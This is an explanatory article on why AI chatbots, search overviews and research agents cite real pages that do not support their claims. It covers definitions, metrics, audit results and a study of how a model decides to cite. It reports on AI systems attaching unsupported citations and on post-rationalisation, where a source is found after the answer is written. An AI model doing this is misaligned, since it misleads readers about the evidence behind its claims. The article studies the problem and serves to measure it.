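# AI citations that do not support the sentence beside them

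## What does it mean for a source to support a sentence?

An unsupported citation is a reference to a real document that does not back the claim beside it. Chatbots, search engines that answer in prose, and deep research agents (models that run many searches and write long reports with links) all produce them. The link works and often leads to a page on the right subject, so a reader who skims or never opens the page has little reason to doubt the sentence.

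These systems run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the program picks one and appends it. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training data, and the procedure has no step for looking up facts.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents that match the user's question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*). Names and numbers in the documents become much more likely to appear in the answer, though others can still appear. In systems where the model writes its own citations, it generates citation markers the same way it generates any other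 token.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false or invented output. In summarisation, statements are judged against the document, so a statement counts as a hallucination if it conflicts with the document or adds something the document does not contain, even something true.

### The bridge example

In an invented example, a web page reads, "Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs, paid for by the county." A model summarises it as "Harrow Bridge reopened in March 2024 after 14 months of repairs led by Dana Cole [1]", where [1] links to the page.

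A claim is one factual assertion that someone can check alone, and the summary sentence holds four:

1. Harrow Bridge reopened.
2. The reopening took place in March 2024.
3. The reopening followed 14 months of repairs.
4. Dana Cole led the repairs.

The page supports claims 1 and 3. It contains no date or person's name, so it doesn't support claims 2 and 4, even though the link appears to support all four. The summary also leaves out who paid, which may make it a poorer summary but isn't a citation error.

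### The "according to" test

A source supports a claim if a reader could conclude the claim from the source's text alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this idea as "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A system produces a sentence *s* and cites *P*, one or more parts of a collection of documents. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*."

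Most readers would accept "According to the page, Harrow Bridge reopened after 14 months of repairs" but would object to "According to the page, Dana Cole led the repairs."

The test only works on a sentence whose meaning is complete. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until we know who he was and when. In the running example of Rashkin and colleagues, the completed sentence is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports that sentence without stating his age at the release, because a reader can work it out by subtraction. Simple inference therefore counts as support. If the Harrow page had also said that the repairs began in January 2023, it would support the March 2024 date, because a reader could count forward 14 months.

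It is less clear how much inference to allow. One of the paper's examples gets the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy by adding the running times of three films. The sum is easy, but the reader must already know that those films make up the trilogy, and readers differ in what they know. Rashkin and colleagues asked five annotators to judge each output and took the majority view. The annotators decided whether they could understand the output before they saw its source, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill in what an ambiguous sentence leaves unclear.

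Annotators had to decide whether the source supported *all* of the information in the output, and their instructions treated misleading wording, missing context and slight changes of detail as failures. By this standard, the bridge sentence fails as a whole. The test does not measure whether the output is true, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the reliability of the source to a separate evaluation.

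### Truth, support and use

A reader can ask whether a cited claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether the model used that page to write it. The answers vary independently, as shown by four hypothetical examples of how the bridge sentence could have been written.

| Claim | What happened | True? | Does the page support it? | Did the model use the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
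| "in March 2024" | County records confirm the date; the model reproduced it from its training data | Yes | No | No |
| "14 months" | The page is wrong and the repairs took 11 months; the model copied the figure | No | Yes | Yes |
| "14 months" | The figure is right, but the model would have written it without the page | Yes | Yes | No |
| "led by Dana Cole" | The word "repairs" on the page made a phrase about their leader likely, and the model supplied the wrong name | No | No | Yes |

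Anyone with the page can check whether it supports the sentence, but checking whether the sentence is true may require other sources. It is hardest to establish whether the model used the page, because its output can be word for word the same whether or not the page influenced it. Finding out requires experiments on the model.

Wallat and colleagues distinguish support from use, calling them citation correctness and citation faithfulness. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. They call it faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. Their definition of faithfulness therefore includes support, so the last row of the table would not qualify. Using "citation faithfulness" for the causal condition alone is more convenient, because otherwise there would be no name for the use of a page that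 does not support the claim. Older papers use "faithfulness" to mean support itself.

Their main concern is what they call post-rationalisation, in which the model produces an answer from its training and then finds a document to go with it. Asked for the capital of Germany, such a model might cite a page stating that Berlin is the capital. That citation would be correct, even though the model did not get its answer from the page. The model might just as easily cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Their experiment on one commercial model suggests that post-rationalisation is common. A citation added afterwards can still help a reader verify the claim, but it does not show where the claim came from.

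### How citations fail

Citations fail in several ways, listed here roughly from the easiest to notice to the hardest:

1. A fabricated document. The reference names a *Harrow County Bridge Review* that nobody ever published.
2. A dead link. The address returns an error.
3. An off-topic page. The link opens a report on a card tournament in Harrow.
4. A silent source. The page is about the bridge but neither states nor denies the claim, as with the reopening date.
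5. A partly supporting source. The page backs some of the sentence and not the rest.
6. A contradicting source. The page gives May 2024 where the summary has March.

A reader can detect a fabricated document by searching for its title, a dead link by clicking it, and usually an off-topic page by looking at its headline. Other problems require comparing the sentence with the source's text. A page can be silent on one claim and still partly support the sentence that contains it, as the Harrow page does when it omits the date but supports other parts of the sentence. Splitting a sentence into separate claims removes most cases of partial support, leaving some claims that the page supports and others that it doesn't mention.

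The order of the last three items is based on judgement rather than measurement. It fits a reader who skims for familiar words, since a contradicting page may differ from the summary in only one word. A careful reader might well find a contradiction easier to catch than an omission, because the contradiction is in one place, whereas confirming that a page never mentions Dana Cole means reading all of it.

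There is better evidence for the general order of the list, though it comes from models acting as checkers, not from human readers. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine legal citations and asked fourteen model configurations whether each cited authority supported the text. The models flagged 93–100% of the errors when an unrelated case replaced the right one. In court opinions, they flagged 74–93% when the replacement came from elsewhere in the same document, and 37–61% when only the page number changed. The page-number figure for legal briefs was 52–83%. A wrong page in the right case is much like a source that is silent on the claim, because it uses the same vocabulary but addresses a different point of law. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found a similar pattern in legal briefs with planted errors. Their best automated checker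 reliably found cases that did not exist but was less reliable at catching wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresented content.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides misrepresentations of real scientific papers more finely, into nine types, and tests whether eight models can name the type. On F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the models scored from 0.92 to 0.99 for "No Evidence" and from 0.19 to 0.43 for "Partial Evidence". This gap is weaker support than it appears for putting partial support near the bottom of the list, because naming an error is harder than noticing one. When the types were collapsed into correct and incorrect, every model scored above 0.89. Also, only 25 of the 1,453 citations were of the partial type, and "No Evidence" includes completely off-topic citations, such as a study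 of moth pheromones cited in a sentence about electronic devices.

Researchers have not settled on names for sources that don't address a sentence, support only part of it or contradict it, or on a name for the whole group. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) uses "extrapolatory" for a reference with too little information to validate the answer, and "contradictory" for one that conflicts with the answer. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses "partially supportive", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, uses "misgrounded", which also covers an accurate account of a case from the wrong jurisdiction. Verma prefers "misrepresentation", and others use "miscitation" and "quotation error".

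"Citation hallucination" is the most misleading of these terms because two papers can both report it and be counting different things. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses it only for references with no valid scholarly record, while the legal taxonomy of Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also includes real cases that do not support the proposition they are cited for.

### Fabricated references

Researchers have counted fabricated references on a far larger scale than unsupported citations, because software can do most of the checking by looking up titles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. Even before chatbots existed, some titles had no match because of garbled formatting or gaps in the databases, and their share was fairly stable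 until late 2022. The researchers treated the later excess over this baseline as a sign of fabrication. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Projected to the end of the year, it came to an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections' 2025 papers, though this total is not a count of individually identified fakes.

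Counting only identified fakes gives a far lower figure. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million they checked in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. Aaron Tay, a librarian, sets this result beside the larger estimate. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz and colleagues also found that the share of papers with a reference to a non-existent paper rose steeply, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

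Even fabricated citations, generally the easiest failures to notice, can be badly miscounted. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) revisited an audit of 50 survey papers in which he had reported that 17.0% of citations led to no identifiable work. Most of that figure came from software that mangled references while extracting them from PDF files. Working from the papers' source files, İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 mixed elements of real publications, and two of those carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm them.

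*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, even when they had real search results.

An unsupported citation passes all these lookups because the document exists and its title, authors and address are correct. To catch the error, a person or program has to check the sentence against the source. The problem is older than language models and was probably always more common than fabrication. A 2015 review of medical journal articles, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite, put the total rate of quotation errors at 25.4%.

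### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard scores for support as part of a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). Citation recall measures whether the cited passages fully support what the system wrote, and citation precision penalises citations that contribute nothing.

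ALCE divides an answer into statements, normally one per sentence. Let *s* be a statement and *C* the set of passages it cites. A natural language inference model classifies whether one text follows from another. Let φ(text, *s*) be 1 if the model classifies *s* as following from the text, and 0 otherwise.

- The citation recall of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
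- A cited passage *c* is "irrelevant" if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it cannot support the statement alone, and the other passages manage without it.
- The citation precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has recall 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

A response's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

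The bridge summary has one statement and one citation. The cited page supports two of the statement's claims but not the whole statement, so recall is 0. Precision is also 0 because it requires a recall of 1.

Scoring by claim gives a different answer. If each of the four claims counts as a statement with its own copy of the citation, claims 1 and 3 score 1 and claims 2 and 4 score 0:

recall = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

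precision = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

This is an adaptation, since ALCE's own unit for prose is the sentence.

When every statement has exactly one citation, precision and recall are equal. They can differ when a statement has several citations or none. A statement with none counts as 0 towards recall and is left out of the precision average. Suppose the summary had also cited page B, which gives the March 2024 date and names Dana Cole as head of the repairs, and page C, on the bridge's construction a century earlier. Together the three pages support the full sentence, so sentence-level recall rises to 1. The original page is needed for the 14 months and page B for the date and the name, so both score 1 on precision. Page C cannot support the sentence on its own, and the other two pages support it without page C, so page C scores 0 and precision is 2/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that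 this rule can overlook partial support. If page B alone had supported the entire sentence, the original page would count as irrelevant even though it supports half of the sentence.

ALCE scored the correctness of answers separately from their citations, and its early results show that similarly correct answers can differ widely in how well their citations support them. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT in 2023 gave 40.4% of the expected short answers with five retrieved passages in its input and 38.3% with none. Citation recall was 73.6% with the passages. It fell to 26.7% when the model answered without them and the system then attached the best-matching passage to each statement.

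Scoring citations by claim instead of by sentence can change the result as much as testing a different system. If every sentence in a report combines three well-supported claims with one invented name, the report's citation recall is zero by sentence and 75% by claim.

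## How often do cited pages fail to support the claim?

Published failure rates range from about 5% to 90%. Researchers tested different systems with different questions, and they also counted failures differently. Some scored single claims, while others scored whole answers. Some accepted support from any page the answer cited, while others accepted it only from the page linked beside the claim.

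### Google's AI Overviews

The largest audit covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single claims and compared every claim with the text of the pages the overview cited, producing 98,020 judgements.

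| What the cited pages do | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Support it in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Never mention it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Contradict it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Disagree with each other about it | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three rows are the unsupported claims, which total 11.0% before rounding. The most common kind is a claim that the cited pages don't address. For example, one overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of its cited pages mentioned. In another case, a cited page contradicted the overview. The overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the page explained that the craft loops around the Moon without entering lunar orbit.

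The 4.4% in the second row could count as supported or unsupported. For example, one claim put the end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony at about 10:30 p.m. No cited page gave an end time for that year, but one gave the 2025 end time and another gave the ceremony's usual length. Readers would disagree about whether those pages support the claim. Counting the whole row as unsupported would raise the failure rate to 15.4%.

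Xu and colleagues tested each claim against every page the overview cited, a median of eight pages per overview. A claim counted as supported if any of those pages supported it, even if the page linked beside it did not. The 11.0% therefore leaves out misplaced links, which re-attribution (keeping the claim and moving its citation to a page that supports it) could repair.

Other features of the audit push the rate up. The researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which supplied 14.2% of the citations, so some claims that looked unsupported may have come from there. To estimate the largest possible effect, Xu and colleagues identified the claims that the collected pages either contradicted or did not address, in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the uncollected pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. This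 is a very generous assumption, because a claim contradicted by one cited page is still in dispute even if a video supports it. If the uncollected pages supported only the claims that the collected pages did not address, the rate would be about 6.7%.

The cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category, but this figure is unreliable. Many of these overviews took temperatures and wind speeds from Google's live data, and the researchers often captured the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. School-closure notices had the same problem. The effect on the overall rate of unsupported claims is small because only 128 of the overviews were in this category. If those were of average length, leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 11.0% to a little over 10%.

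Two people checked the method by hand. In 100 overviews, Grok had extracted 1,379 claims, nearly all of them valid, and missed 273 facts, so the audit covers about five-sixths of what the overviews asserted. On a separate sample of 100 verdicts, the human reviewers agreed with 98 and found the other two too lenient. The sample of queries is a bigger limitation, because it was drawn from topics trending that spring, and more than a third of the overviews were about sport.

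### Health questions

Health was the best category in that audit, with 94.8% of claims supported. A later audit of health overviews put the figure at 56.7%.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions on 16–18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, in which physicians wrote a scoring guide for each question. The 3,474 usable overviews contained 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or bullet point. The researchers could check about half of these, 12,175, against a cited page. Another 4,996 were factual statements with no citation, and 4,271 were headings or conversational text. For the remaining 2,618, the researchers could not retrieve at least one cited page and found no support in the others.

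HallOumi, an open model for comparing generated text with source documents, classified 47.1% of the checkable statements as supported by the cited pages. One of the failures was an overview's advice to a parent to keep their child awake after a bump on the head. None of the pages cited for this advice contained it.

HallOumi was too strict. Two coders judged 100 of the statements by hand and considered 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, a sensitivity of 76.1%, and it rejected 30 of the other 33, a specificity of 90.9%. A standard formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects a measured rate for a test with known error rates:

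corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the error rates come from only 100 statements. It also does not account for the 2,618 statements with unretrieved pages. HallOumi's uncorrected support rate of 47.1% would rise to 56.5% if those pages supported every one of these statements, and fall to 38.8% if they supported none.

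The two health figures are far apart, but the audits differ in almost every respect.

| | Xu and colleagues, health category | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 94.8% | 56.7% (47.1% before correction) |
| Questions | Trending searches | Benchmark questions, median 31 words |
| Date | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Overviews | 74 | 3,474 |
| Unit | One claim | One paragraph or bullet point |
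| Verifier | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Pages that could provide support | Every page the overview cited | Only those cited for that statement |

Agnoli and colleagues attribute their lower rate to harder questions and a different verifier, but neither seems to be enough to explain it. Their coders read the cited pages and found support for only 67 of 100 statements, so even a perfect verifier would probably have produced a rate well below 94.8%. On single questions of 44 words or fewer, the support rate HallOumi measured rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%. The topic or style of the questions may matter more than their length. Agnoli and colleagues also mention a test by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, that the *New York Times* reported in April 2026. Oumi used the same classifier on AI Overviews and found 67% of statements supported.

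The rule for matching claims to pages probably explains a good part of the gap. Health overviews in the spring audit cited a median of 11 pages, and a claim is much more likely to be supported when any of the 11 counts. Neither team scored its overviews under the other's rule, so the size of this effect is unknown. The 94.8% also comes from only 74 overviews. For someone who clicks the link beside a piece of health advice, the 56.7% is more relevant because it measures support from that link alone.

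The overviews' medical accuracy was almost unrelated to whether their citations supported their statements. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' scoring guide, and the correlation between its score for accuracy and completeness and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Errors by the two automatic graders would weaken any real correlation, and there was a faint one, 0.06, on the shorter questions. Even so, a reader of these overviews could not have used good citations as a sign of good advice. One possible reason is post-rationalisation, in which the system finds links after writing the answer, but Agnoli and colleagues could not separate this from other explanations, such as cited pages being out of date.

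### Deep research agents

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as deep research agents and scored their reports one sentence and citation at a time. A program tested whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page matched the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The paper calls this last test Fact Check, and a page scored zero on it if it contradicted the facts, omitted them or left the judge uncertain.

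For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of links opened and 81–96% of pages were on topic, but only 39–77% of citations passed Fact Check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest Fact Check score and GPT-5 Mini the lowest. For GPT-5.4, one link failed in 2,159 tests and 93.7% of pages were on topic, but only 47.7% of citations passed Fact Check. Someone who checked its reports by opening links and glancing at headlines would have found very little wrong. The three openly available models scored 24–51% on Fact Check and produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the questions.

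Several features of the method make these scores less reliable than they look, and at least two probably make them too low.

When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation. If a paragraph has four sentences about Harrow Bridge and one link at the end, and the linked page covers only the last sentence, the program records one success and three failures. That is fair if the link was meant for the whole paragraph, but many writers would intend it only for the last sentence, and then the other three are uncited rather than wrongly cited. The rule penalises models that place one link per paragraph more than models that place one per sentence, so it could also affect the ranking.

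The model that judged the topic received only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention a limit for Fact Check, but if the same limit applied, any fact further down a long page would have counted as missing.

Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but each model may have answered only 30. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30 (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on), and several of these values are impossible with 130 questions.

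### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They capped tool calls (such as searches or page visits) at seven levels from 2 to 150 and scored the resulting reports the same way.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6, Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
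| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, an average drop of 42 percentage points. At every level, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues call this information overload, meaning that a model attaches facts to the wrong page more often when it has to combine more pages.

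GPT-5.4's score falls mostly at the two ends of the table, by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and by another 20 between 100 and 150. Between 10 and 100 calls, it falls only 9 points. The figures at the ends deserve the most suspicion, particularly at the low end, because an agent that can make only two calls has few pages to cite. The paper does not give the number of citations at each level. The percentages are consistent with very small counts (78.6% is 11 out of 14, and 80.0% is 4 out of 5), but also with larger ones. If GPT-5.4's starting score is based on 14 citations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 92%.

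The rule about closing citations could also produce such a decline. If an agent that searches more writes longer paragraphs with a link at the end, the program assigns more sentences to each link, and the score falls even if the model cites just as accurately. Scoring only the sentence containing the link would show how much the rule affects the score.

The decline for Claude Opus 4.6 is steadier and harder to attribute to one odd measurement. Both models probably cited less reliably when they searched more. Overload is a reasonable explanation, but longer reports with more detailed claims would also score worse, and the experiment's results fit both explanations.

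### Newer models

The developers have since released newer models. The closest test of some of these models had them quote from supplied documents, which is easier than citing the open web. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools in summer 2026 on the PDFs of 102 meteorology articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. For each article, each tool had to supply a supporting quotation and its page number. A script then searched for the quotation in the PDF.

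Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 100 quotations, all word for word and on the page it named. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, gave 101 genuine quotations with three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM, running Gemini 3.5, altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and more than half of the accurate ones were not on the page it gave.

These results are much better than the Fact Check scores, at least for Codex and Claude Code, but a tool can give a real quotation from a source and still describe the source wrongly. The same tools also had to classify whether each article discussed the Spanish plume in substance or only mentioned it, and they classed 40–79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A sentence such as "this article examines the Spanish plume" would often have been unsupported, even with a genuine quotation and a correct page number beside it.

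NotebookLM also did worse when it wrote prose. Its literature review contained two direct quotations, both with faulty citations. One citation had the wrong page number, and the other credited a published article with a sentence that came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

### Citations to biomedical papers

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited citations to scientific papers and clinical trials. Three models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered unsolved biomedical questions using PubMed and other databases. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) led to no existing record.

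Many of the real records did not support the claim. In one answer, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy remained at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, so only the link was wrong.

GLM-5.1, which also served as the verifier, classified 4,649 citations using the title and abstract of each cited work. It classified 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the verifier, the share that did not support the claim was 10.6%. DeepSeek-V4 produced most of the citations, so these pooled figures largely describe that model. With GLM-5.1 as the verifier, the share that did not support the claim was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1 itself, though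 the last figure comes from only 97 citations.

Jeong's 15.9% failure rate is far lower than the rates for deep research agents, but much of the difference comes from how the studies treat citations that partly support a claim. Onweller and colleagues scored citations as pass or fail, so a paper that backs half of a sentence could easily fail. If all of Jeong's partly supporting citations counted as failures, the rate would be 62.6%. That figure is uncertain because Jeong's text elsewhere puts the partly supporting group at 28.1%, which does not match the breakdown by model.

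Jeong repeated the check on 149 citations using the papers' full texts, which may contain support that the abstracts leave out, and found 16.1% unsupported, almost the same share as before. The true rate could still be lower, because people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did in a small check, and specialists have not yet reviewed the sample.

The benchmark's own reference answers, which a language model also wrote, had the worst result in the paper. Nearly all the papers they cited were real, but in a sample of about 360 citations, roughly 74% did not support the claim. Jeong did not use those citations to score the models.

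### News

The error rates in the news audits are high partly because they cover more than unsupported claims. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reports a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked eight chatbots to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers had chosen excerpts that led to the original article within the first three Google results, so the task was not hard for a search tool.

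This test measures how well a chatbot can trace a quotation, which is different from how often a cited page supports a summary. A chatbot could do badly on the test and still cite the right page when it starts from that page. The test does show how bad links were in early 2025, when 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. The frontier models that Onweller and colleagues tested a year later had working links at least 94% of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but broken links no longer seem to be the main problem.

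In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a broader study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. That category includes missing attributions as well as misleading and incorrect ones, so it doesn't isolate unsupported citations. The 31% is also a share of answers, not of citations, so a long answer can be included because of one bad attribution.

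### From claims to whole answers

The highest failure rates are measured per answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, asked seven models medical questions and found that 50–90% of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. They used GPT-4 to check the statements, and in the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with doctors 88% of the time.

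Rates per answer are easy to confuse with rates per claim. Xu and colleagues cite the 50–90% result as a share of "response statements", but it is a share of answers. The same figure would be much more alarming as a rate per claim.

A small failure rate per claim becomes a large one per answer because a single failure is enough to spoil the answer. If each claim has a probability *p* of being supported, and the claims succeed or fail independently, then the probability that all *n* claims in an answer are supported is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With 12 claims that are each 95% likely to be supported:

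0.95¹² = 0.54

If 5% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 46% of answers with 12 claims will contain at least one unsupported claim. Longer answers are more likely to contain one. Even if each claim is 99% likely to be supported, a research report with 100 claims has only a 37% chance of being fully supported.

Real errors are not independent, as the AI Overviews data illustrate. The average overview had 12.9 claims, and the cited pages supported 89.0% of all claims. If errors were independent, about 22% of overviews (0.89^12.9) would be fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% were. Unless something else explains the gap, the errors must have been concentrated in fewer overviews than chance would produce.

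Differences in length explain part of the gap between 22% and 41.9%, because short overviews are much more likely to be free of errors. If half of the overviews had 4 claims and half had 22, the average would be 13. With independent errors at the same rate, 63% of the short ones and 8% of the long ones would be fully supported, or 35% overall. The actual overviews had between 0 and 64 claims, so length could account for a good deal of the gap.

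Independent errors explain the worst overviews less well. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. If every overview had 13 claims and errors were independent, only one or two overviews in the sample would fall below half. Very short overviews would add some more, since an overview with a single claim falls below half whenever that claim is unsupported, but they would have to be common to bring the total to 205.

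At least some of the clustering comes from the audit. An overview of today's weather may contain a dozen figures, and if the cited page has changed by the time the researchers capture it, most of those figures will be judged unsupported. A video that the researchers could not read would affect every claim that came from it. The systems may also cause some clustering, for instance when the search finds no good page and the model answers anyway.

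The results for GPT-4 with retrieval in Wu and colleagues' preprint also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, but only about half of its responses contained one. If errors were independent, a typical response would need to have only about two statements to produce those rates, and answers to medical questions are usually longer than that.

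If errors cluster within answers, a reader who finds one unsupported citation has more reason to check the rest of that answer than the average error rate would give them.

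## Why does a model attach a link to a claim the page does not make?

A model writes a citation marker token by token, like the rest of its answer. Suppose its summary of the Harrow Bridge page has reached the words "repairs led by Dana Cole". The next token could be a full stop, a comma or an opening bracket. The bracket is likely because the model was instructed to include citations, and because brackets often follow similar statements in its training text. A digit is the most likely token after a bracket, so the program picks "1" and then a closing bracket. Software outside the model then links the marker to the first page on its list.

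No step in this procedure checks the claim against the page. Training can make the model more likely to add a bracket after a supported claim than after an unsupported one, because the page's text is in its input. But the model can still add one when the page never mentions Dana Cole. The link works either way, because the software supplied the address.

Some other systems have the model write the whole web address, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that the model may then write one from memory instead of copying one it visited. Others finish the answer first and then search for a passage that resembles each sentence.

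When a model writes numbered markers, the bracket determines whether a citation appears, and the digit determines which page is cited. Training influences when the model writes a bracket. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that training data strongly affects which sentences a model treats as needing a citation.

### What triggers the bracket?

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what makes it start a citation. They gave it one-fact questions, each with a single document, and told it to cite the document if it contained relevant information and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

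The researchers ran each question twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run gave the model the relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The other run gave it a distractor, a sentence of the same structure and length about something else, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" (an invented example). The researchers then checked whether the model predicted an opening bracket or a full stop straight after its answer.

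They used activation patching to trace the difference between the two runs. This kind of model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer the token has a list of numbers, called an activation, that holds what the model has computed about it so far. Attention heads update the list with information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers transform the numbers already there. Activation patching copies an activation, or one component's output, from one run into the same place in the other. If a copy from the relevant-document run makes the bracket more likely in the distractor run, that part of the model carries something that promotes citing.

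Van Dort and Heuss measured the preference for citing as the model's raw score (its logit) for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. They expressed the effect of each patch as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

Each term is the bracket-minus-stop difference in that run. For example, if the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −6 with the distractor and −1 after the patch, the score is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the preference for citing. Copying from the distractor run into the relevant one instead shows which parts citing depends on.

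One of the most important places was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet copying the activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss propose that the early layers detect "Uganda" in the document, then mark its appearance in the question as a repeat. That mark travels through the later layers to the point where the model either opens a bracket or ends the sentence.

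Many components contribute to citing. Disrupting one attention head in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. Citing may therefore require several conditions to hold at once.

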